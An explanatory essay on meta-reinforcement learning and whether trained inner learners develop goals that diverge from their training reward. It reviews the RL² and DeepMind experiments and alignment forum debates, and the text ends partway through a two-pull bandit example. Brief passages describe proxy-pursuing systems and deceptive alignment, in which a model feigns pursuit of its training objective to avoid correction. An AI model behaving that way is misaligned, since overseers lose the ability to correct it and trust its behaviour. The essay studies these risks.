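# Do Learned Learners Acquire Goals of Their Own? What Meta-Reinforcement Learning Shows About Misaligned Inner Objectives

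## The two claims and the experiments behind them

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a neural network by trial and error on many related tasks, so that the finished network can learn a new task of the same family within a few attempts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, until the network's actions earn a high reward. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) note in *RL²* that the best systems of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari game, while a human tester needed two hours. In meta-RL, the slow adjustment runs across the whole family of tasks and produces a network that learns quickly by itself. The experimenters can then freeze the weights, which stops the slow algorithm, and the network still improves at each new task with practice.

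Because the weights are fixed, the improvement must come from changes in the network's activity. These networks are recurrent, meaning that part of their activity at one moment feeds back in as input at the next, which gives them a memory. Something similar happens when a chatbot continues a pattern from a few worked examples pasted into it, since the language model's weights normally stay fixed throughout the conversation.

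Some writers on AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend) saw these networks as a warning. Their argument combines two claims. The weaker claim is that training on varied tasks produces systems that are themselves learners. The stronger claim is that these learners come to pursue objectives that differ from the reward they were trained on. The meta-RL experiments of 2016 and 2018 are good evidence for the weaker claim but did not test the stronger one. In 2020, forum users disagreed about whether the experiments offer indirect evidence about the stronger claim.

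### The human case and the vocabulary

The example of human evolution connects the two claims. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more copies of them, and over a very long time it produced brains that learn within a single life. People want food, company, sex and status, among other things, but hardly anyone wants many copies of their genes in later generations. For most of human history this difference had little effect, because wanting sex led to children anyway. Once contraception was available, large numbers of people had sex without having children.

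Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed a general vocabulary for this story in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their example is the decision not to have children. Their terms "base optimiser", "base objective" and "mesa-objective" correspond to "outer optimiser", "outer reward" and "inner objective" below.

| Term | Meaning | In the human case | In meta-RL |
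|---|---|---|---|
| Outer optimiser | The process that shapes the system from outside | Natural selection | The algorithm that adjusts the weights |
| Outer reward | The quantity by which that process selects | Inclusive genetic fitness | Total reward over a task |
| Inner learner | A system that improves at a new task through changes in its own internal state | A brain, within one life | The recurrent network with frozen weights |
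| Inner objective | What the system itself works towards, if anything | Food, sex, company and so on | Unknown, and possibly nothing |

The last row includes "if anything" because a product of optimisation need not optimise for anything itself. Selection for fitness produced plants, but on Hubinger and colleagues' account a plant isn't trying to achieve anything; it carries out routines that selection favoured. They reserve the word mesa-optimiser for a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a model does this depends on its internal structure, so good results alone cannot show it. Their example is a bottle cap, whose designer did the optimising and which keeps water in the bottle very reliably without optimising for anything.

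An inner learner and a mesa-optimiser are therefore different things. A network might adapt to new tasks through a large stock of trained reactions to what has just happened, without any search. A planner that searched through moves using a fixed scoring rule would be a mesa-optimiser, but it would never learn anything. Hubinger and colleagues do connect the two ideas in a footnote, which cites the experiments of Duan and colleagues as evidence that a recurrent network can learn an optimisation algorithm. They offer evolution only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

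Much of the confusion about meta-RL comes from running together four statements, each of which is stronger than the one before it:

1. The policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) adapts to its history.
2. The policy runs a learning algorithm.
3. The system has an inner objective.
4. The inner objective diverges from the outer reward.

A gambler playing two slot machines could stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss. This rule adapts to history, but it needs only one bit of memory, and few people would call it a learning algorithm. The gambler could instead keep a running estimate of what each machine pays, try both for a while and gradually settle on the better one. This is a decent learning algorithm, but whether it involves an objective is already debatable. It ends by picking the machine with the higher estimate, but it may contain no representation of "more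 money" as a goal that the gambler could pursue in other ways if the casino closed.

A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates divergence. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward there, so success in these mazes can't show which objective the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives would lead the agent to different places. An experiment on the stronger claim needs a situation like this, in which the outer reward and the suspected inner objective would lead to different actions.

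### How the training works

Each task in these experiments is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each step. The experimenters need a distribution of such tasks, such as thousands of mazes with the target in different places. Duan and colleagues use "trial" to mean a series of attempts, or episodes, at one task.

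1. The software draws a task at random and clears the network's hidden state, which is the activity it carries from one step to the next.
2. At each step the network receives four things: the present observation, its own last action, the reward that this action brought, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. From these inputs and its hidden state the network computes a new hidden state and a next action.
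4. When an episode ends, the agent goes back to a starting position in the same task, but the hidden state carries over. Whatever the network has picked up about this particular maze is still available.
5. After a fixed number of episodes the trial ends, and the software draws a new task and clears the hidden state again.
6. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights so as to raise the reward collected over the whole trial.

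Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective of the outer optimiser in a general form. In slightly simpler notation it reads:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{f_\theta,M}\Big[\sum_{k=K+1}^{H}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_{k,t}\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $M$ for a task drawn from the distribution $p$, and $H$ for the number of episodes in a trial. The reward at step $t$ of episode $k$ is $r_{k,t}$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards within an episode count slightly less. The first $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks, and the second averages over the possible trials on one task. $f_\theta$ is the inner learning procedure, which in a recurrent network is the way the hidden state changes as experience comes in. $K$ allows for episodes at the start of a trial that do not count towards the score,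 but the experiments below have none.

The network becomes a learner because its reward is summed over the whole trial. A step that earns nothing but reveals where the target is can lead to much more reward in later episodes, so the outer optimiser strengthens whatever led to that step. Duan and colleagues argue that, because the best actions differ from task to task and the input doesn't name the task, a network can do well only if it works out from its own experience which task it is in. In technical terms, the task is partially observed, meaning that the current observation does not reveal everything that matters.

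The formula also bears on the stronger claim, because it scores only the reward a network collects. Two networks that collect the same reward on the training tasks get the same score, even if they work differently inside or might be said to have different goals. So the formula neither rules out nor favours a divergent inner objective that yields the same reward in training.

### Bandits, random tasks and mazes

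Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, wanted to know whether a learning procedure found this way could compete with those designed by hand. They began with bandit problems, named after slot machines. The player has $n$ pulls to spread over $k$ arms, each of which gives one unit of reward with a fixed probability unknown to the player. The difficulty is dividing the pulls between finding the best arm and exploiting it. They drew the probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, used 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls, and averaged the total reward over 1,000 new problems.

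The comparison algorithms included the Gittins index and Thompson sampling. The Gittins index is optimal for a closely related version of the problem in which play never ends. In Thompson sampling, the player draws a guess from its current beliefs about the arms and acts as if the guess were true. The next problems had more structure. They were random tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, where each action also changes the state, and each episode lasted 10 steps. The table shows selected results.

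| Problem | Random play | Best hand-designed method | Network of Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bandit, 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Bandit, 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random tasks, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random tasks, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

The network matches or slightly beats the specialised methods when it has a short time to learn and falls behind when it has a long time. Duan and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the result on the short random tasks. Ten episodes are too few to estimate all 140 unknown quantities of such a task, and a procedure trained for exactly this horizon can stop exploring sooner than the general-purpose methods do. Because the network fell short on the largest bandit, they also trained the same kind of network to imitate the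 choices of the Gittins method, and it then performed as well as that method. So the network could represent a better learning procedure than the one it had learned, but the outer algorithm had failed to find it.

In the third test, the agent navigated a maze using first-person images. It earned 1 for reaching a target, lost 0.04 for every step and lost a further 0.001 for bumping into a wall. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and the experimenters then tested it on 1,000 new ones. Successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In larger mazes than any it had trained on, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. The second path was as short as the first or shorter in 91.7% of small mazes and 71.4% of large ones.

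So the agent remembered something, though imperfectly. It sometimes forgot where the target had been and started exploring again, and its paths in the third, fourth and fifth episodes were no shorter than in the second. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs depending on the random starting weights.

These three tests measured only reward and path length. They show that the policy adapts to its history. The bandit results can also fairly be read as evidence that it runs a kind of learning algorithm, because the network performs about as well there as procedures that everyone calls learning algorithms.

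### A learning algorithm unlike the one that trained it

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, 2016) presented nearly the same design in the same month. It uses "episode" to mean a full encounter with one task, so its network needs no flag for the end of an attempt. Wang and colleagues were interested in whether the inner learner would come to exploit a hidden regularity in a family of tasks.

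They began with two independent arms and 100 pulls. After 20,000 training episodes they froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new problems. They measured cumulative regret, which is the expected reward lost by pulling worse arms than the best one. The network lost less than Thompson sampling did and more than the Gittins index, in an average over the five best of 100 settings of the training parameters. When they withheld the reward from its inputs and left everything else in place, performance fell to chance. In a bandit this has to happen, since the payouts are the only evidence about the arms. (In other tasks a network can infer from different observations what earns reward.)

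Next they linked the two arms, so that a high payout probability on one meant a low one on the other. Networks trained on linked arms did about as well on such problems as the Gittins method, and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms, because they had learned to assume the arms were linked and kept applying that assumption where it was false. This failure outside the training distribution is an ordinary loss of skill, and gives no evidence that the networks' goal had changed.

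In one variant, the inner learner gives up immediate reward to get information. Each episode had eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the position of the good arm changed with every episode. The eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but its exact reward indicated the position of the good arm, so a reward of 0.2 meant arm two. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the good arm four times. This yields 20.55 on average, whereas searching the first ten arms without that information would yield about 11. The outer reward calls for exactly this behavior over five pulls, though it could look like curiosity that nobody had put there.

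Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, later proposed that the brain works this way. In their theory, dopamine acts as the outer algorithm and slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly through its own activity. To support the theory, they had networks perform tasks from experiments on people and animals. Three of these simulations have been prominent in later arguments because each shows one way the inner algorithm differs from the outer one.

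**The volatile bandit.** Two arms have opposite payout probabilities. In some stretches of 100 pulls these stay put, at 0.25 and 0.75; in others they swap between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 pulls. A sensible player gives recent results more weight when things are changing fast. To measure this, the experimenters fitted a standard model of learning to the choices of the network, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which the estimated value $V$ of an option moves towards each new reward $r$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of the surprise:

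$$V \leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With its weights frozen, the network behaved as if $\alpha$ rose in volatile stretches and fell in stable ones, as it does in human players. About 37% of the network's units signaled the current volatility. Wang and colleagues stress that the inner learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer one, which they set to 0.00005.

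That comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two rates have no common unit. The outer rate scales changes to thousands of weights, while the inner rate scales changes to a single estimate of value. The better evidence is that the inner rate changed with the circumstances while the outer algorithm was switched off.

Psychologists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free learners, which repeat whatever has brought reward, from model-based learners, which use knowledge of how the task works to look ahead. In the 2018 version, the player picks one of two actions. Each action leads to its own second-stage state 80% of the time and to the other action's state 20% of the time. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

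Simple model-free learners and model-based learners respond differently to a reward that follows an uncommon transition. The model-free learner repeats its action because the action was followed by reward. The model-based learner switches because the other action is more likely to lead to the state that was just rewarded. The network switched, although a model-free algorithm had trained it.

In their 2016 paper, which used a slightly different version of the task, Wang and colleagues doubted that such choices showed the network was planning. A model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation could make the same choices, and they suspected their own network worked this way. In 2018 they reported more evidence of planning. An analysis of choices over several past trials counted against one such model-free explanation. They also examined the network's reward prediction errors,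 which are the differences between the reward it predicted and the reward it received. The predictions of a model-based planner accounted for 89% of the variation in these errors, and the part of the model-free predictions that did not overlap with them accounted for practically none.

That is good evidence that the network had learned the task's structure, but weaker evidence that it was searching. The task has only two arrangements of reward, so a network could behave the same way by inferring which one was in force and producing the one response it had been trained to give in that case. This difference matters for deciding whether to call the network a mesa-optimiser.

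**The Harlow task.** In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six rounds he brought out two new objects. Practised monkeys guessed in the first round with each new pair and chose correctly from then on. The 2018 simulation replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. The network chose a photograph by turning its gaze to it, and received a reward of 1 for a correct choice or a penalty of 1 for a wrong one. In tests with photographs that had never appeared in training, successful networks performed at chance in the first round and almost perfectly in the second. To check that the network was associating the right picture with its role, a control experiment replaced the unrewarded picture in every round. The results were the same. The measure throughout was the rate of correct choices.

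### Different algorithms, the same reward

Wang and colleagues were right to emphasise the differences between the two levels in these experiments, all of which are differences in *how* the system learns. The inner learner adjusted its own learning rate. It used the structure of the task, while the outer algorithm had no model, and it learned from one example, while the outer algorithm had needed many thousands of episodes.

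None of the experiments measured a difference between the objectives of the two levels, and their design made one unlikely to appear. With one exception, the network received as input the same reward number that the outer algorithm used to adjust the weights. The test tasks came from the training distribution or close to it. Under these conditions, a network that aimed for a high reward input would make the same choices as one that aimed for the picture with the reward behind it, or one that had no objective and only well-trained responses.

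The exception is a simulation from the 2018 paper that came closer to separating the two levels. The task offered a safe arm, which always paid 1, and a risky arm, which paid 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5. The part of the network that chose the actions received the prediction error instead of the reward. At test time, Wang and colleagues altered this signal to imitate experiments in which other researchers had used light to switch rats' dopamine cells on and off. For example, they lowered the signal when the risky arm paid out, or raised it when the arm failed to pay. The payouts and the network's weights did not change. The network's preferences followed the altered signal, much as the rats' preferences had.

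So falsifying the reward signal an inner learner receives can lead it away from the outer reward. This falls short of showing a divergent objective, because the divergence came from the experimenters and did not arise in training. The network's choices between two arms also can't show whether it was working towards a high signal or using the signal only as evidence about which arm gave reward, in which case it was misinformed.

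### Is such learning unavoidable?

Alignment writers were drawn less to any single result than to a remark about how easily the effect arises. Matthew Botvinick, the senior author of both DeepMind papers, said in an interview that a second learning algorithm will inevitably appear if a system has memory, reinforcement learning shapes that memory, and the system trains on a series of related tasks. The papers make slightly weaker claims. In 2016 Wang and colleagues wrote that earlier experiments with these ingredients were "almost certain" to involve the same kind of learning, whether or not anyone had described them that way. In 2018 they called three conditions jointly sufficient for the effect: a recurrent network whose inputs include its recent actions and rewards, a model-free algorithm that adjusts the weights, and an environment that poses a series of interrelated tasks.

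The wording about inputs, which the spoken version leaves out, is important because a network with memory and plenty of related tasks stays at chance on bandits if it receives no information about the reward. That information need not be an explicit number. Wang and colleagues suggest that the taste of juice would be enough for a monkey. The tasks must also differ enough that no fixed course of action is best in all of them. Otherwise, a network could do perfectly well without learning anything about the task at hand.

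Even with everything in place, training often fails. Of the 50 networks trained on the Harlow task for the 2018 paper, 14 reached top performance. In the 2016 version, 43% did so with the better of two architectures and 26% with the other. Some of these failures may have had little to do with learning to learn, since the networks also had to process photographs and keep facing a simulated screen, and much of the early training was spent learning those skills. Still, the failures show that inner learning is "unavoidable" only in a limited sense. A network that scores well on such a family of tasks will have become an inner learner, because there is no other way to score well. But whether a training run produces such a network depends on the architecture, the outer algorithm and the random starting weights.

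## The case that emergent learners make divergent goals more likely

In August 2020 Adam Scholl posted notes on Botvinick's interview and the 2018 paper to a forum where people discuss AI alignment. He thought the experiments were a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation, and he took them as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce it. He was alarmed that nobody seemed to have set out to create the inner learner, which by his account surprised the DeepMind group.

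The inner learner was partly designed. Duan and colleagues set out to get a learning procedure from training, and both teams gave their networks past rewards to learn from. But nobody wrote the procedure itself, such as the rule by which the network stops trying new arms and settles on one. This is enough for the argument, because it means nobody wrote down what the procedure works towards either.

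Scholl asked in his notes whether the two algorithms can diverge, and he answered with the learning rates from the volatile bandit, which show a divergence in method. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made the connection to goals in a separate post. In the first version, he called the emergence of learning algorithms "significant evidence" that mesa-optimisation is common in existing machine learning, and "suggestive evidence" that inner alignment problems (mismatches between the outer reward and the inner objective) would be common in near-future systems.

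Demski distinguished systems that search from systems that control. A searcher compares options and picks the one that scores best, while a controller, such as a thermostat, steers towards a result by simple reactions. Another forum user, Nevan Wichers, had pointed out that the experiments gave no evidence of search, and Demski had thought of controllers as fairly harmless because they don't plan. An inner reinforcement learner seemed to him an awkward case because it might not search but can still adapt to new situations and produce behavior that nobody has seen before. He also noted that the inner algorithm might be model-based, which he thought brought it somewhat closer to a system that could model and manipulate the people training it. It is only slightly closer, since the model in the two-step task may amount to knowing which of two states is currently rewarded.

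Neither writer set out the whole argument in steps. Combined with the analysis by Hubinger and colleagues, it runs as follows:

1. Training on varied tasks produces inner learners that nobody designed.
2. A learner needs something to learn towards.
3. The outer optimiser checks how the system behaves in training and does not check its inner objective.
4. Many objectives fit the same behavior in training.
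5. So some inner learners will have objectives that diverge from the outer reward when conditions change.

### Why a learner would form inside a learner

Hubinger and colleagues give a general reason to expect something like this when tasks are varied. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidate policies in half. Suppose the outer optimiser can spend $P$ bits, and the environment contains $N$ kinds of task that each need a completely different policy. It can tune the policy for each kind of task, or it can build a system that does $x$ bits of optimising on the spot, at a cost of $f(x)$. The optimisation that goes into any one task is then

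$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

The outer optimiser has to divide its tuning among all $N$ kinds of task, while the trained system can direct all its effort at the task in front of it. Suppose the outer optimiser has $P$ bits of tuning to spend, and uses $c$ of them for each of the $x$ bits of optimising that the trained system can do on the spot. Each kind of task then gets $P/N + x(1-c/N)$ bits in total, so building the system raises the total when there are more than $c$ kinds of task. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they wrote it for systems that search. The reasoning seems to carry over to systems that learn, and it fits the meta-RL experiments, where the tasks varied too much for any fixed routine to solve them.

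The outer algorithm already estimates how valuable each state and action is, and uses these estimates to guide behavior. It sounded a bit absurd to Demski that training would build another such scheme inside the first instead of just getting the estimates right. He thought of two possible explanations.

One explanation is that the outer reward is sparse. If reward comes rarely, the outer algorithm learns slowly, and an inner learner could speed up learning by giving itself a reward of its own that arrives sooner. The other explanation, which Demski thought perhaps more likely, is that the outer learning rate is too low or adapts badly, and the inner learner corrects for this by adjusting its own rate.

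Only the sparse-reward explanation introduces a new objective. For example, an agent in a maze might get no reward until it reaches the target, and learn to reward itself for every new corridor it sees. In small mazes, this would lead it to the target quickly. In a very large maze with the target near the entrance, it might walk past the target to see more corridors. By contrast, a better learning rate changes how fast the agent revises its estimate of an arm's reward, but the agent is still estimating the same reward.

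The published results fit the learning-rate explanation better. In the volatile bandit, the inner learning rate rose and fell with the circumstances, and a substitute reward would have added little because every pull gave the network fresh evidence about the arms. An inner reward was more likely to form in the mazes of Duan and colleagues, but the experimenters measured only reward and path length, so nobody knows whether one did.

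Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, suggested a third explanation in the comments on Demski's post. The outer algorithm can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it. If acting well already requires learning from what has happened so far, the trained model has to do that learning itself. Another commenter doubted that timing was fundamental, because an algorithm can update the weights after every step. He suspected that weights are poorly suited to storing a running record of an episode, while a network's activations can store it in whatever form is convenient. Neither explanation involves a new objective.

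### What training leaves open

To improve, any learner must treat some results as better than others. Treating this standard as an objective, as the argument does, is a large assumption. The gambler who keeps running estimates, for example, may judge results only by whether the estimates match the payouts. The premises about what training checks come from an analysis of mesa-optimisers, which have an objective by definition, so those premises apply to inner learners only if the assumption is sound.

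Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the outer reward $O_{\text{base}}$ and the inner objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ as one optimisation nested in another:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big),\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big)$$

A trained system with weights $\theta$ may have its own objective and pick the policy $\pi_\theta$ that is best by that objective. The outer optimiser picks the weights by how well that policy scores on the outer reward, so the inner objective affects the score only through the policy.

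Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else in the training environment can light the lamp, and the outer reward depends only on the lamp. A system that aims to press the button and a system that aims to light the lamp will both press as often as they can. An observer could work out from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp, but the outer optimiser can't use the delay to favour one system over the other, because they behave identically.

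The button in this example is a proxy, a feature that correlates with the outer reward in training but can stop doing so later. Hubinger and colleagues call a system that pursues such a feature proxy-aligned, and they illustrate two simple forms with a cleaning robot. A robot that aims to sweep dusty floors will clean them as a side effect, until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot that aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors as a means to that end, until it finds that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant instead. Either robot would score very well in a training environment that offered neither opportunity.

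So a divergent objective could survive training, but this alone doesn't make one likely. Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might favour proxies. A system that pursues a proxy doesn't have to keep working out what leads to the outer reward. They give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes, and who has to reason that stubbing a toe will slightly reduce its chances of having children two decades later. A child who wants to avoid pain doesn't need this calculation. A proxy can also be simpler to represent, and it can be useful earlier in training, since a system needs some understanding of how its actions affect the proxy before it can benefit from knowing how the proxy leads to the reward. For this last reason, they expect that systems may begin with proxies and possibly move closer to the outer reward later.

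They note that evolution and machine learning differ here. Early humans could not have learned about DNA from their senses, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an elaborate inborn model of what genes are. A network that receives its reward as an input can much more easily acquire reward as a goal.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that when training can't tell many objectives apart, most mesa-optimisers that do well will have the wrong one, because far more wrong objectives than right ones fit the data. This conclusion depends on training picking among those objectives fairly evenly, which it may not do. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP that when two models behave the same way in training, the difference comes down to inductive biases, the tendencies of a training process to find some kinds of solution rather than others. The meta-RL experiments did not measure whether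 training tends to favour some objectives over others, so they give no estimate of how often an inner learner would end up with a proxy.

Hubinger said on AXRP that continuing to train a system after deployment adds a way to correct mistakes, but that the system still has to act in each new situation before it can be corrected, which is too late if the mistake is irreversible. He also described a system that understands it is in training and temporarily pursues the outer reward so that further training won't change its real objective. He and his co-authors call this deceptive alignment, and it would take a far more capable system than a network that plays bandits.

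### Are humans a case of it?

Humans are the argument's only positive example. Scholl had said that people do not regularly suffer catastrophic failures of inner alignment, even though, according to Wang and colleagues' theory, one learning system in the brain trains another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied in the thread that humanity as a whole is such a failure. He wrote that natural selection had optimised people for inclusive genetic fitness, and that only a tiny fraction of them could even define it correctly.

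Scholl and Yudkowsky could both be right, because they were comparing different things. Scholl was comparing two systems inside one brain, and by "catastrophic" he meant fatal to the organism. Yudkowsky was comparing natural selection with the brains it produced. Another commenter added that such a failure need not look like a malfunction, since creatures with very different goals all have reasons to stay alive and gather resources.

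The case also fits Demski's sparse-reward explanation quite well, as a reader of his post noticed. A life provides feedback to natural selection only through the offspring it leaves, while hunger and pain give the brain feedback within minutes or seconds. These inner signals are proxies in the sense above, and contraception shows that at least one such signal can reward behavior that doesn't increase fitness.

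In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (2022) argues that people regularly trade off fitness against other things they value. He separates this observation from the more controversial claim that an AI system whose objectives included goodness only in the way ours include fitness would not produce a particularly good future. The observation about humans could be true even if the claim about AI were false.

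One objection is that humans act on evolved dispositions and do not represent fitness at all. A taste for sugar helped people survive when sugar was scarce, and it still works the same way in a supermarket. On this view, a person has a bundle of such dispositions, and it is misleading to say that evolution gave people the wrong objective, because it may not have given them an objective in the required sense. This is a serious problem for any account in which a single inner objective replaces the outer reward. But the human case is still relevant, because people also plan for goals other than fitness, as a couple does when they decide against children and use contraception for twenty years.

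Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) disputes the evolutionary half of the comparison. Sotala argues that "evolution optimised humans for fitness" is shorthand and technically incorrect. Evolution selects for particular traits at any given time, and those traits can change. If a drought leaves only hard seeds, for example, birds with strong beaks will have more young. Biologists can then calculate the fitness of strong beaks, but this number only measures how strongly selection favours the trait, and the birds were never under pressure to care about it. Sotala sees reason to expect minds that aim at the traits selection favoured, as people do whenever they satisfy a biological need, but not minds that aim at fitness itself. His alternative title, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*,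 states the opposite of the lesson usually drawn from evolution.

His description of fitness has support from outside the AI debate. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

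The implications for AI are less clear. One reply to Sotala's post accepts most of his facts and concedes that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy, but still finds natural selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. This seems right about contraception. Sex no longer leads to offspring as reliably as it once did, whether we describe selection's target as fitness or the desire for sex. But Sotala's version weakens the comparison with training. A reward function in reinforcement learning is an explicit quantity that can stay the same throughout training. If evolution has no such fixed target, its failure to instil one in humans is poor evidence that reinforcement learning would fail too.

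Another comment on Sotala's post argues that animals don't aim to maximise fitness because doing so would take too many resources. A dragonfly's brain is too small to understand fitness, and a brain large enough would need more space and energy than a dragonfly can spare. This agrees with the case of the stubbed toe. It suggests that how far the human precedent applies to AI depends on how much computation it takes to represent the outer reward, and a trained network might need little. But resource limits and ignorance can't fully explain the human case. Our ancestors knew what grandchildren were, and a plan to have as many as possible would have tracked fitness better than the mixture of curiosity, comfort and status-seeking people ended up with.

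Some participants have drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. One contributor to the discussion *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* calls humanity "an excellent example of inner alignment success" because the species has been enormously successful at passing on its genes. That success shows how well humans have scored on the outer reward so far, but the stronger claim is about what they aim at. The agent that seeks red things also scores perfectly while the doors are red, and fails when they are blue. Still, humanity's success is evidence against the idea that a divergent objective must soon ruin performance on the outer reward.

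Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, criticised a related use of the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly jump, as human abilities did once culture took off. Pope's central observation about evolution is that animals learn a lot in their lifetimes, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and selection only slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes his account of evolutionary history. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether.

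Pope's argument is about how fast abilities grow, so it bears on goals only indirectly, by pointing to a difference between evolution and ordinary training. Meta-RL experiments resemble evolution more closely in this respect than most machine learning does, because the inner learner loses what it has learned when a new task begins, and only the small changes to the weights carry over.

Even if humans are a clear case, they are only one case, and people chose it because humans have goals of their own. The argument was still going on in November 2024, when *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* pointed out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. The human example can show that an outer optimiser can produce a learner with its own goals, but not how often this happens.

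### What the writers took back

Several people who had found the meta-RL results alarming changed their minds during the discussion, mainly because of a comment by Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah argued that the results follow from basic theory about tasks in which an agent can't see everything it needs to know. Scholl added a note to his post that Shah and Hubinger disagreed with his reading. Hubinger objected that the results don't show anything about the internal structure of the models, and so are not really evidence about mesa-optimisation. However, Hubinger's own 2019 paper had described such research as the closest existing work to producing mesa-optimisers.

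Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, had first commented that the finding made mesa-optimisation look likely and hard to avoid. He then added that he was less sure of this, and that the finding might be evidence only for people who hadn't understood the theory well enough to predict it. He suspected he would have predicted it if asked. The moderator who had promoted Scholl's post withdrew the endorsement, without having checked Shah's criticism either.

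Demski replaced his opening claim with a statement that there was only a small amount of evidence for it. But he also said that thinking the matter through had made him considerably more inclined to expect inner alignment problems. He was persuaded by the idea that good prediction and learning lie on a continuum. A system that predicts the weather in a place where rain always lasts two days needs only a simple rule. If the length of wet spells varies, it must use data from recent days, and if the patterns themselves keep changing, it must infer from recent weather which pattern now holds. Its predictive model then begins to look like a general learning algorithm, though nobody has added a new agent to it.

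Demski had previously thought of inner alignment problems as a kind of freak event, but he now saw no reason why larger systems would not keep moving along this range. But a system that moves along it becomes a better learner, which is again the weaker claim. To conclude that the system has a divergent goal, Demski still needs the premises that a learner has an objective and that training does not determine this objective.

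## The case that the results show only good policies for partly observed tasks

Rohin Shah's comment, the one that led several people to soften or withdraw what they had said, called the finding "extremely basic RL theory". His complaint was aimed less at Scholl than at the forum, which had given Scholl's post a record score. In steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a bandit problem, the player can't see which arm pays best, and can only find out by pulling arms and keeping track of what happens.
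2. The best policy for such a task therefore depends on past actions and rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning, when it works, finds policies close to the best one.
4. A network trained on many bandits will therefore try the arms first and then settle on the better one, with no change to its weights.
5. AI researchers have long studied bandits, and they call the procedures that solve them "learning algorithms". This makes an ordinary policy look like a learning algorithm that has sprung up by itself.
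6. Anyone who knew the theory would have predicted the result, so seeing it should not change their mind.

Shah compared the bandit player to a network that plays the video game Pong. That network uses the ball's position to decide how to move the paddle, and nobody finds this remarkable. The bandit player also needs information to decide how to act, but that information comes from the past.

Shah did not deny that the networks learn. When Scholl asked him about this, he agreed that one can reasonably describe such a network either as responding to its observations or as having produced a separate learning algorithm. They disagreed about whether people learn anything new from the second description.

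### A bandit with two pulls

The argument is easiest to check on the smallest bandit where learning is possible. It has two arms, and the player gets two pulls. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand.

The first pull earns 0.5 on average, whichever arm the player chooses. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures on an arm, the best estimate of its success rate is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. One success raises the estimate to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3, while the estimate for the untried arm stays at 1/2. The player has four possible rules for the second pull.

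| Rule for the second pull | Average reward over both pulls |
|---|---|
| Same arm, whatever happened | 1.000 |
| Other arm, whatever happened | 1.000 |
| Same arm after a success, other arm after a failure | 1.083 |
| Other arm after a success, same arm after a failure | 0.917 |

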